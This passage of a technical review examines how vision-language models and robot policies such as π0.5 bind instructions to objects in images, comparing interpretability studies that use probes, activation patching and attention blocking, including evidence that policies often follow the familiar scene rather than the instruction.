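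The order of the stages is plausible, but a model can show a two-stage order without rewriting its image tokens. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar sequence at a text position. The model receives a picture of six objects and a caption covering five of them, and has to describe the sixth. At the last token of the caption, the state first represents where the missing object is, with a peak at layer 19, and later what it looks like. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a closer parallel in a vision transformer trained with language as an additional input. Its middle layer separates scenes that contain the object in question from those that don't, later layers pick out the object itself, and the final layer groups the pictures by answer. Because that network had language input from the start of training, the result doesn't show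 that an ordinary VLM does the same.

### Prefixes that describe the picture

Text before an image can change the image's tokens even when the text contains no request. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, looked at the value vectors of image tokens, the part that other tokens receive through attention. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, these values contain enough information to outline the object a phrase refers to. The researchers do this by selecting the image positions whose values best match the phrase's vector. They then tested whether a text prefix makes the values more useful for such tasks.

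| What the image values have to do | No prefix | Relevant prefix | Random prefix | Wrong prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the object a phrase describes | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | – |
| Match parts of objects across photographs | 46.1 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Label regions of daytime street scenes | 69.7 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Label regions of night-time motorway scenes | 63.4 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

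The relevant prefix was a caption in the first row, the name of the object's class in the second, and a sentence about the time of day and the place in the other two rows. The random prefix described a table with croissants and tea. Since random and wrong prefixes made the values slightly worse, the gains must come from the text's content rather than its presence.

The large gain is for the motorway at night, where the prefix describes the whole picture. The caption adds half a point for outlining one object, the task closest to binding. The prefixes also describe the scene without setting a goal, so these results are much better evidence for the general claim that language changes visual representations than for the specific claim that it marks the requested object.

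The same study suggests that models may not use everything in their image tokens. In one test, the model had to pick which of two pictures shared the art style of a third. On 33.3 percent of all the test's questions, the image values pointed to the right answer but the model answered wrongly. Similarly, even if a mark on the banana is easy to find, the model might not use it.

### How local is the change?

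If the question marks an object, that object's tokens should change most. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, looked for this in Qwen3-VL-8B, using a photograph of a living room with a sleeping cat and football on the television. One question was about the sport and the other about the cat. When the image came before the question, the image tokens were identical under both questions at every layer. When the question came first, the cosine similarity between the image tokens under the two questions fell to 0.825 by the final layer.

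But the change was spread over the whole picture. About 95 percent of it was the same for both questions, so most of it may have come from having any question before the image. After Abhinandan and colleagues removed this shared part, the rest was still not concentrated on the television or the cat.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a mark, although it comes from one photograph and a model that feeds visual features into several layers of its language model, which may blur local changes. The two studies also measure different things. The size of a change sums differences across thousands of dimensions, most of which may have nothing to do with the question. A probe or a steering vector relies on one direction that recurs across many pictures, and the change along that direction can be small. I think both results can hold, with a small, local mark inside a large, diffuse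 change, but nobody has yet shown this in the same model and the same pictures.

Information about an object can also lie outside its own tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped image tokens between the left and right sides of pictures of coloured squares. When the swap included both the squares and the strips of background around them, the model gave the colour of the wrong square. The paper concludes that the vision encoder spreads information about left-to-right order over the background tokens. An intervention on the 16 tokens of an object may therefore miss part of what the model uses to find it.

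### Asking first makes the models worse

Song, Lepori and Pavlick had to use a prompt order that these models handle badly. Abhinandan and colleagues compared prompt orders on NaturalBench, which counts a group of four image-question pairs as solved only if all four answers are right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 27.7 percent of groups with the question last and 10.2 percent with the question first, while InternVL3-8B solved 35.5 and 27.6 percent. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) reports a similar loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, where accuracy falls from 62.1 to 45.3 percent.

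This doesn't invalidate the experiments with coloured shapes. InternVL3-8B got between 92 and 100 percent of those questions right before any intervention, so the models could do the task in this order. But the mechanism found there is not the one these models depend on in their usual format, where the image comes first and its tokens cannot attend to the question.

The loss seems to arise after the image tokens. Gupta and Gandelsman copied the state of the last token from an image-first run into a question-first run of InternVL2-8B. From around layers 18 to 20, this repaired most of the wrong answers. Abhinandan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by blocking attention in Qwen3-VL-8B:

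| What the answer position can no longer read | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| The image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |

When the question comes first, the answer position doesn't need to attend to it directly. Any influence the question has on the answer must then pass through the tokens in between, nearly all of which are image tokens. This looks like the image route in a VLM. But before any blocking, the model answered only 57.6 percent of these 250 yes/no items correctly, and guessing would get about half, so it may not have been using the question much.

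A better test of whether the rewritten tokens are useful puts the question both before and after the image. The first copy changes the image tokens, and the second is close to the answer. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two similar pictures to captions made of the same words, repeating the question raised Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy to 37.5 percent, from 31.8 percent with the question only after the image. On NaturalBench, it made no difference to that model and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 27.7 to 19.1 percent. Letting the question change the image tokens therefore does not reliably improve answers, at least in models trained mostly with the image first.

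### From answers to movements

The steering results also depend on strong, tuned interventions. Song, Lepori and Pavlick added their vectors over blocks of 15 layers, more than half of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Success over such a block doesn't show where the mark normally has its effect, so the evidence for two separate stages comes mainly from the probes and projections. The researchers also chose the coefficient and layer range that worked best on validation data. That is a reasonable way to test whether the vector can control the answer, but the resulting success rates are close to the best case.

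None of these experiments involves a robot. A VLM can name the object left of a blue square in one or two words, but a model controlling a robot arm has to locate a banana to within a few centimetres, and do so again after every chunk of movement, when the gripper may cover part of it. The vectors also come entirely from flat shapes on a grid, and the modulation experiments cover only colour and form, though size, orientation and distance would matter at least as much for grasping.

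Robot training could also make the mark weaker or stronger than it was in the backbone, depending on how often the scene alone reveals the task. In π0.5 the image tokens can attend to the instruction without any change to the prompt order, and we know from patching that they can redirect the arm. We don't yet know whether they do so through anything like the reference mark, because no one has tested Song, Lepori and Pavlick's vectors on a robot policy.

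## The view that word tokens collect what the image holds

On the rival account, image tokens continue to encode information about the picture, and text tokens retrieve from them what is needed to answer the question. The image tokens don't need to mark which object the question is about.

### From image to question to answer

Much of the early evidence comes from Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They studied four LLaVA models, open VLMs that connect an image encoder to a language model with 32 or 40 layers. They used six types of question about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset, such as whether a door is wood or metal and whether it is to the left or right of the bed. The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly, about 920 per type.

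They blocked attention between two groups of tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window up through the model. At each step they measured how far the probability *p* of the original answer changed:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The last position is the text position from which the model generates its answer.

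| Connection cut | Where the cut matters | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens reading the image | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Question tokens reading the image | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Last position reading the question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% |
| Last position reading the image | Hardly anywhere | Close to zero for most types |

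The two drops for the question tokens have different causes. GQA marks where each object is, so the researchers could cut off the patches showing the objects in the question separately from the rest of the picture. Cutting off the rest of the picture causes most of the early drop, and cutting off the relevant objects causes most of the later one. The question tokens therefore seem to take in the general scene first and the relevant objects a few layers later. The last position then reads the result from the question tokens.

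### Measuring the transfer

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much of the answer ends up in the text tokens. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they averaged the image tokens into one vector, $X_V$, and the question tokens into another, $X_L$. They then split the information that the two vectors hold about the answer *Y* into four parts:

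$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + \mathrm{Syn}$$

*R* is the information that both vectors contain, $U_V$ is only in the image vector, $U_L$ is only in the question vector, and Syn is available only from the two together. $U_L$'s share of the total starts climbing steeply around layer 19. In the last layer, $U_L$ makes up about 82 percent and $U_V$ about 6 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the language tokens.

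The image's share is low partly because the attention mask keeps LLaVA's image tokens from attending to the question. They may contain every fact in the picture and still not determine which one is the answer. The amounts are also implausibly large. A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit, but the estimated total for a question type with yes/no answers in GQA is 13.6 bits. The method compresses the vectors and treats them as roughly Gaussian, so its results are useful at best for comparing relative amounts.

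Wu and colleagues also blocked all attention from question tokens to image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They expected $U_V$, Syn and the total to rise. All three did for questions about spatial relations and logic, where the total rose by 8.6 and 4.1 percent, but the total barely changed for choices between attributes or categories. For one question type, which includes questions about where an object is, $U_L$ rose by 9.5 percent, even though the question tokens no longer had access to the image. Wu and colleagues interpret this rise as compensation, but tokens without access to the image have little to compensate with. The experiment is weak support for a transfer of visual information.

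### Deciding which source to trust

*Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions that depend on the instruction, which are closer to what a robot needs. The researchers gave VLMs a picture and a text that supported different answers, and instructed the models to trust one of them. They used 2,000 of these cases, mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and blocked attention in three layers at a time.

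Cutting the instruction tokens off from the picture or the text pushed the models towards the wrong source, while doing the same to the generated tokens made little difference. The instruction's position just before the answer could explain this, so the researchers compared two parts of the instruction, the words that name the source to trust and a request to answer in a single word. Only the words naming the source needed access to the picture and the text, even when the two parts swapped places.

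To find where the decision forms, the researchers decoded the instruction tokens' states at each layer as if they were the model's final output. When the model followed the instruction, the right answer scored higher than its competitor about half the time in the early layers and over 95 percent of the time in the deep ones. A few attention heads account for much of this effect. Blocking the top 40, about 5 percent of the total, reduced how often the model followed the instruction to "trust the text" by around 60 percent. Blocking 30 hardly affected performance on general tests. Accuracy on TextVQA, for example, which asks about writing in pictures, went from 63.1 to 63.3 percent.

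The instruction tokens can also collect the image information needed for longer answers. In a captioning test with misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 18.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Cutting the generated tokens off from the image in layers 14 to 16 left the score at 18.4, while cutting the instruction tokens off from it in the same layers reduced the score to 0.8.

### Nouns and answer options

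In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied which words take in visual information. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B short videos and had each model choose between two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. They blocked attention to the video in all layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for descriptions that differ in a spatial detail or in the cause of an event.

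| What can no longer read the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request to choose | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| All text in the prompt | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| The response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Anything (no video) | −13 | −19 | −13 | −15 |

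Blocking the prompt's text removed most of the benefit of having the video, even though the response still had direct access to the video. Within the options, nouns were consistently among the words that depended most on the video. Descriptions that differed in the order of events showed no such clear pattern, but both models scored below chance on those even with the video.

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that VLMs bind an object's location to its name by linearly adding a location code to the activations of the word for the object. The models then reason about location through the language tokens.

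### Some answers come straight from the image tokens

The blocking experiments all show what a model can do without a connection, which may differ from what it does when the connection is there. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore added patching. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two pictures with the same question but different answers, and copied the question tokens' states from one run into the other at every layer. The question tokens then reflected one picture while the image tokens reflected the other, so the answer showed which tokens the model relied on.

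| Task | Pictures | Answers that follow the text tokens | Change in accuracy when text tokens can't read the image | Change in accuracy when the last position can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Simple shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name an object | Photographs | 3.3% | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | Simple shapes | 98.0% | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | Photographs | 91.4% | −34.9 | −1.5 |
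| Say where an object is in the picture | Simple shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Say where an object is in the picture | Photographs | 89.9% | −18.3 | +3.6 |

The model reads the answer directly from the image tokens when it names an object. Blocking that connection doesn't hurt performance, because the text tokens also contain the answer. A blocking experiment alone would therefore have missed the direct connection. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and pasted in text-token states from a normal run, the model still named the object correctly in 100 percent of cases with shapes and 81.9 percent with photographs.

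The route visual information takes through a model depends on the task and the input. With one shape on a white background, Qwen3-VL-4B reads the shape's location from the image tokens. In photographs, where it may first have to find the right object among others, it gets the location through the text tokens. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also makes object naming depend more on the text tokens, while rewording the question changes little. The pattern held in Qwen3-VL models with up to 32 billion parameters.

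When LLaVA-1.5-7B's text tokens were cut off from the image, its accuracy at naming shapes fell by 75.5 points, to the level it reached without any picture. The same intervention did not change Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy. The 2024 study by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used only LLaVA models, which may explain part of the strong dependence on text tokens that they found. However, patching suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B also names shapes directly from the image, which conflicts with the result of cutting off its text tokens.

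The text tokens don't always collect everything in advance, either. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count objects and cut off its access to the image at different moments. The model needed the image only while it processed the question if it answered immediately. But when it reasoned step by step, losing the image during the answer made it less accurate, unless the prompt already listed the colours it needed. Text tokens seem to store the information that the current question requires, and a longer answer can require more.

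### A summary near the end of the prompt

Information can also collect at a text position that has no content of its own. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024, later published at ICML 2025), Luo, Darrell and Bar studied tasks such as naming a country's capital. They specified each task with text examples, image examples or an instruction, and stored the model's state at a separator token near the end of the prompt. This state, called a task vector, was similar for all three ways of specifying the task.

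Pasting in a task vector can also work better than putting examples in the prompt. When the researchers gave the VLM Idefics2 five text examples followed by an image, it was right 18 percent of the time. When they removed the examples and pasted their task vector into the run with the image, accuracy rose to 51 percent. A vector from an instruction can also override a different question in the prompt. When two questions about a picture conflicted, Idefics2 attempted the pasted one in 36 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when that question was in the system prompt.

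A task vector can specify what to do but not where anything is in a new image, because it comes from a run that never included that image. It is therefore not yet a bound goal. In the equation *G* = *V*(*S*), it resembles the requested object *S* rather than the place *G*.

### Which order each experiment used

These findings would count against the image-token view only if the image tokens could attend to the question. The models here use causal masks, so image tokens can attend to the question only if it comes before them.

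| Study | Order | Could image tokens read the question or task? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | Image, question | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Image, question | No |
| *Instruction Anchor* | Image, text, instruction | No |
| Testa and colleagues, main experiment | Video, text | No |
| Testa and colleagues, control | Text, video | Yes |
| Salazar and colleagues | Image, question | No |
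| Osaka and colleagues | Image, question | No |
| Luo and colleagues, prompts with text examples | Examples, image | Yes |

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that information cannot pass from the question back to the image in their set-up. Most of these experiments therefore could not have detected the reference mark that Song, Lepori and Pavlick report, so they don't refute it.

The control by Testa and colleagues, run only in Qwen2.5-VL, used a prompt order that let the video tokens read the text. Blocking them from doing so still affected the model's preferences, but less than the cuts in the main experiment, and blocking either option alone had almost no effect. This is mild evidence that the image tokens matter less, since the model rarely handles this prompt order.

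Luo and colleagues also found that task vectors group by task but image embeddings do not. They based this on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which mostly reflects large differences and could easily miss a small effect on one object's embeddings. A fair comparison needs a model in which image and word tokens can attend to each other, and two runs with the same picture and different questions. Salazar and colleagues kept the question and changed the picture, so their patching could not have revealed an effect of the question on the image tokens, whatever attention mask the model used.

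### What this predicts for a robot policy

If robot policies work this way, where to reach should be encoded at the object's name or at later text positions. The image tokens should describe everything on the table without indicating which object the robot should fetch. In policies with a closed image route, such as MolmoAct2, the text positions are the obvious place to look. OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero when its text tokens could not get information from the image, which fits this prediction, although such a drastic intervention could also break the policy in other ways.

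The matching might instead happen at the action tokens. They could get the name "banana" from the text tokens and use it to find the matching patch among the image tokens, much as the last position in Qwen3-VL-4B gets an object's identity directly from the image. The text tokens would then contain *S* but not *G*.

To test whether the text tokens determine where the arm goes or only name the object, an experimenter can keep the instruction "pick up the banana" and swap the positions of the banana and an apple. The experimenter records the text tokens with the banana on the right and pastes them into a run with the banana on the left. The arm should go right, to the apple, if the text tokens determine the place, and left, to the banana, if they only name the object. Changing the instruction instead would not separate these possibilities, because tokens copied from "pick up the apple" include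 the word "apple", and the arm may go to the apple even if those tokens contain nothing about the picture.

Results from VLMs favour the first outcome on a cluttered table, since Qwen3-VL-4B located objects in photographs mostly through its text tokens. But an answer like "left" needs much less precision than a grasp, so the word "banana" might store only a rough location, with the exact outline left in the image tokens. In that case, the pasted text would send the arm to the wrong side of the table, and its last few centimetres of movement would depend on the apple there.

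## The view that the scene, not the instruction, picks the task

On the third view, the arm usually repeats what robots did at that table in the recordings, regardless of the instruction. A mark on the banana's patches, or a location stored at the word "banana", matters only if the arm then goes there, so if this view is right, the tokens contain little binding that affects where the arm goes.

### What the training data reward

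People usually record robot data by repeating one task many times in the same setting. A picture of the setting then almost gives the instruction away, and *LangForce* derives a limit on what the instruction can add. With *v* for the picture, ℓ for the instruction and *a* for the action:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information the instruction gives about the action beyond what the picture gives. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the picture is known. If the instruction at our table were always "pick up the banana", the right side would be zero bits. If ten instructions were equally common there, it would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

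*APT* (2026) extends this to the training loss. If the remaining uncertainty is at most ε, the lowest loss that a policy can reach from the picture alone, $L_v$, is at most ε above the lowest loss it can reach with the instruction as well, $L_{v\ell}$:

$$0 \le L_v - L_{v\ell} \le \varepsilon$$

*APT* concludes that training from a random action expert drifts towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler. The inequality does not establish this conclusion. Ignoring the instruction hardly raises a policy's training loss, but reading it doesn't raise the loss either, and a backbone that already links words to pictures could steer training towards using the instruction.

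*LangForce* tested how well a policy can perform without instructions by hiding them during training. On 24 RoboCasa tasks for a humanoid robot, this policy succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. The table shows results from the corresponding test on LIBERO, along with results from *When Vision Overrides Language* for three policies trained with instructions but tested without them. All figures are success rates in percent.

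| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LangForce*'s baseline | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| *LangForce*'s vision-only policy | Never present | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed for the test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Removed for the test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | Removed for the test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

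The vision-only policy's results show that three of the four suites hardly require an instruction. A policy trained with instructions may still use them, and the three lower rows suggest that policies differ in how much they do. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT loses little success outside LIBERO-Goal, while π0 loses most of its success on every suite. But an empty prompt is an unfamiliar input, so π0 may need some text there without making much use of its meaning.

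The results differ with more varied data. On BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings, the vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full policy. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable, but the vision-only loss is over 60 percent higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from those recordings, the vision-only policy succeeded in almost no trials, while the ordinary baseline succeeded in 55.2 percent.

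The choice of backbone also affects how often a policy follows the scene instead of the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, using a different camera angle for each, and then swapped the angles. SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter policy, never did the task that matched the camera angle instead of the requested one. The version with a PaliGemma backbone made this error more often than any other SmolVLA variant they built.

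To see where the camera angle takes effect, they compared the action tokens' average final state *h* with its usual value for the requested task and for the task that matches the angle:

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

A positive *m* means that the state is closer to the task suggested by the camera. Blocking the action tokens from the image one layer at a time showed that the image pushes them towards that task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the language then pulls them back, but in the policies more prone to the shortcut, this correction is weak or reversed. Policies trained on the same data can therefore differ in whether the instruction or the scene prevails.

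### Familiar scenes with other instructions

A stricter test gives the policy a meaningful instruction that conflicts with the familiar task. LIBERO-CF does this with requests for other objects in the background, for different targets in longer tasks, and for objects absent from fine-tuning. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports the grounding rate and how often the gripper touches the object from the scene's original task. The figures are percentages averaged over all four parts of the benchmark.

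| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches original object | Completes requested task | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The two touching rates can add up to more than 100 percent because the gripper can touch both objects in one run. On requests involving background objects, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9 percent of runs, so the scene doesn't always determine the task.

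The researchers then removed the original task's object from these scenes. The share of runs in which the model touched the requested object rose from 39.3 to 68.5 percent for π0.5 and from 6.8 to 31.9 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Some of this gain may come from having fewer objects to bump into. Still, it suggests that the models tend to reach for the familiar object when it is present, and that π0.5 can often reach the requested object once the familiar one is gone.

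The positions where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials support a similar reading. They clustered tightly around the original object with the original instruction and still centred on it with no instruction. With a new instruction, they spread around both objects. The new instruction does shift the movement, and the paper's proposed remedy, counterfactual action guidance, amplifies that shift.

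If one task per scene causes the problem, adding tasks to the same scene should help. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) varied the requests within fixed LIBERO layouts and found that π0.5 largely ignored the changes. Training on a single added task raised success on that task from 0 to 90 percent. With many added tasks, success reached only 28 percent, so the policy can learn a new request in an old scene far more easily than it can learn to handle requests in general.

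### Asking for another object

*Encoded but Not in Control* combines this kind of test with measurements inside the models. It covers π0.5, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The last two are world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, the researchers replaced the original target's name in the instruction with that of another object on the table. The robot could see and reach every alternative, and all of them appeared in the training data. The researchers counted the robot as going for an object if it made a committed approach or tried to manipulate the object.

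| Policy | Setting | Goes for original object | Goes for requested object | Completes original task | Completes requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
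| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |

The real-robot tests used six layouts of the same six objects, and the policies favored the original target about as strongly as in simulation. Poor motor control doesn't easily explain these results, because the policies usually complete the original task. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues find the same scene shortcut in OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, but in their runs π0.5 mostly goes to where the requested object was during training.

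### The request is still inside the model

The policies could fail in this way because the new instruction never affects their computation. To check, the *Encoded but Not in Control* team took one successful run per model and recorded the inputs each time the policy planned a new chunk of actions. They then repeated the planning with changed instructions, keeping the pictures and the starting noise the same. At every layer, and at every step from noise to movement, they applied the model's own output layer to the unfinished action states. This gives a provisional action â for layer *l* and step *s*, which they compared with the one under the original instruction:

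$$D_q^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{d}\left\lVert \hat{a}_q^{(s,l)} - \hat{a}_{\text{orig}}^{(s,l)} \right\rVert^2$$

Here *q* is the changed instruction and *d* is the number of action values. In all four models, random sentences changed the provisional actions most, followed by naming another object in the scene, then naming an absent object. The instruction clearly reaches the part of the model that produces movement. But *D* measures only the size of the change, so the provisional action might not have moved towards the requested object. The shift score would be more informative because it takes direction into account.

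Linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, both before and after fine-tuning. This accuracy is less surprising given that the probes used the average state of the instruction tokens, one or more of which spell out the object's name. Recovering "milk" from those states shows that the model still encodes *S*, the requested object, but doesn't show that it has located the milk.

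A second probe, which identifies the scene from the same averaged states, is more relevant to where binding happens. All six real-world layouts used the same six instructions, so the words alone could not reveal the layout, and the instruction tokens must have picked up information from the image. The word-token view predicts this kind of transfer, but identifying the layout does not show that the tokens encode where the milk is.

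### A small share and a changed arrangement

The researchers next estimated how much the action tokens receive from each kind of input. They summed the attention-weighted values over all layers and heads and compared the sizes of the resulting vectors.

| Policy | Instruction's share on LIBERO | On RoboTwin 2.0 | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

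RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* describes the instruction's contribution as weak, but it makes up a quarter of the total, which is considerable when image tokens far outnumber instruction tokens. The measure also covers only the direct route and counts anything that arrives by the image route as visual, including information from the instruction, so a low share doesn't mean the instruction has little influence.

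Fine-tuning also changed how the instruction tokens' states are grouped. In the base version of π0.5, the states clustered by requested object in a two-dimensional map at every layer the researchers inspected. After fine-tuning, they still clustered by object in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in layers 6 and 13. In the last layer, they were more spread out but still partly grouped by object.

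To put numbers on this shift, the researchers decomposed the states of both versions into 12 shared components. For each component, they calculated how much of the variation the scene could explain ($R^2_{\text{scene}}$), how much the requested object could explain ($R^2_{\text{object}}$), and how much the two could explain together ($R^2_{\text{both}}$):

$$\text{scene's part} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{object}}, \qquad \text{object's part} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{scene}}$$

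From the second layer on, in all 12 components, fine-tuning raised the part that only the scene explains and lowered the part that only the object explains. GR00T N1.7 showed a similar shift.

This pattern fits the scene shortcut, though the paper does not claim that the new arrangement causes it. A model that correctly links words to objects could produce part of the same pattern. If the state at the word "milk" includes the milk's location, it has to vary with the scene as well as with the word. That location depends on the combination of word and scene, but the calculation adds their effects separately, so it would leave much of the combined effect unexplained. A more direct test would be to check whether a probe can read the requested object's location from these states in a layout it was not trained on.

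### Replaying one task inside another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's internal states while it completed one task. They then pasted those states into the same policy, step by step, for an entire run in another task's scene. In π0.5, they overwrote the states of all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert.

They scored the result by how similar the new actions were to those of the recorded task and to those of the task that belonged to the scene. The main score leaves out steps where the two similarities are nearly equal. A second score includes those steps, and for some models the two scores differ greatly.

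| Policy | Follows recorded task, near-ties left out | Follows recorded task, near-ties included | Completes the scene's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The second score compares gripper velocities for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, so their two columns aren't strictly comparable. In π0.5, random vectors of the same size made the arm follow the recorded task only about half the time, which is chance level.

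Grant and colleagues interpret the pasted states as a motor program tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They tested this on a real UR10e arm running a fine-tuned π0.5. When they pasted in states from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction asked for a plush toy. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26 runs. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs with pasted states, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

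However, the injection happens in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0). By then the policy may already have worked out its movement from the image and the instruction, and injecting the finished result would reproduce the old movement regardless of what had selected it. The comparison runs on the UR10e suggest this, because without injection the arm went to the displaced object, so this π0.5 could evidently use the current image, at least for a shift of that size.

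Another of their findings is weaker than it looks. Changing the object's name didn't significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up. But every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket, so the gripper's final position would hardly show which object the arm had picked up.

### Goals in the backbone, movements in the expert

The injection experiments also suggest that the action expert and the backbone play different roles. In SmolVLA, pasting states into the expert made the arm follow the recorded task in 78.6 percent of runs, compared with 25.6 percent for the backbone. Wrong states in the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while wrong states in the backbone mostly left it stalled. Probes on SmolVLA recovered the physical state of the robot and scene much better from the expert than from the backbone.

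In π0.5, a probe for the current goal was 56.4 percent accurate at the backbone's first layer and 76.4 percent accurate at layer 13. In the expert, it stayed between about 62 and 67 percent. The difference is modest, but an intervention on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks supports it. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 runs. When they pasted the average states from the true instruction into the same positions at one backbone layer, it completed the task in 137 runs, almost as many as the 139 with the true instruction.

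Edits to the backbone also restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The prompts contained no goal, so these edits don't show whether an edited goal could override a different one in the instruction.

### When several goals share a scene

In the abstract of an earlier workshop version of their paper, Grant and colleagues wrote that "vision completely dominates language" and reported that empty prompts did not reduce success. The current version uses over 420,000 runs instead of 25,000, and its finding about empty prompts is the opposite. An empty prompt lowers π0.5's success rate from 91.0 to 31.6 percent on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6 to 5.8 percent on LIBERO-Goal.

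The current version instead argues that policies use language only when the scene does not determine the goal. This is still too strong, because each scene in LIBERO-Object has only one training task, yet SmolVLA's success rate there falls from 89.2 percent to zero without a prompt.

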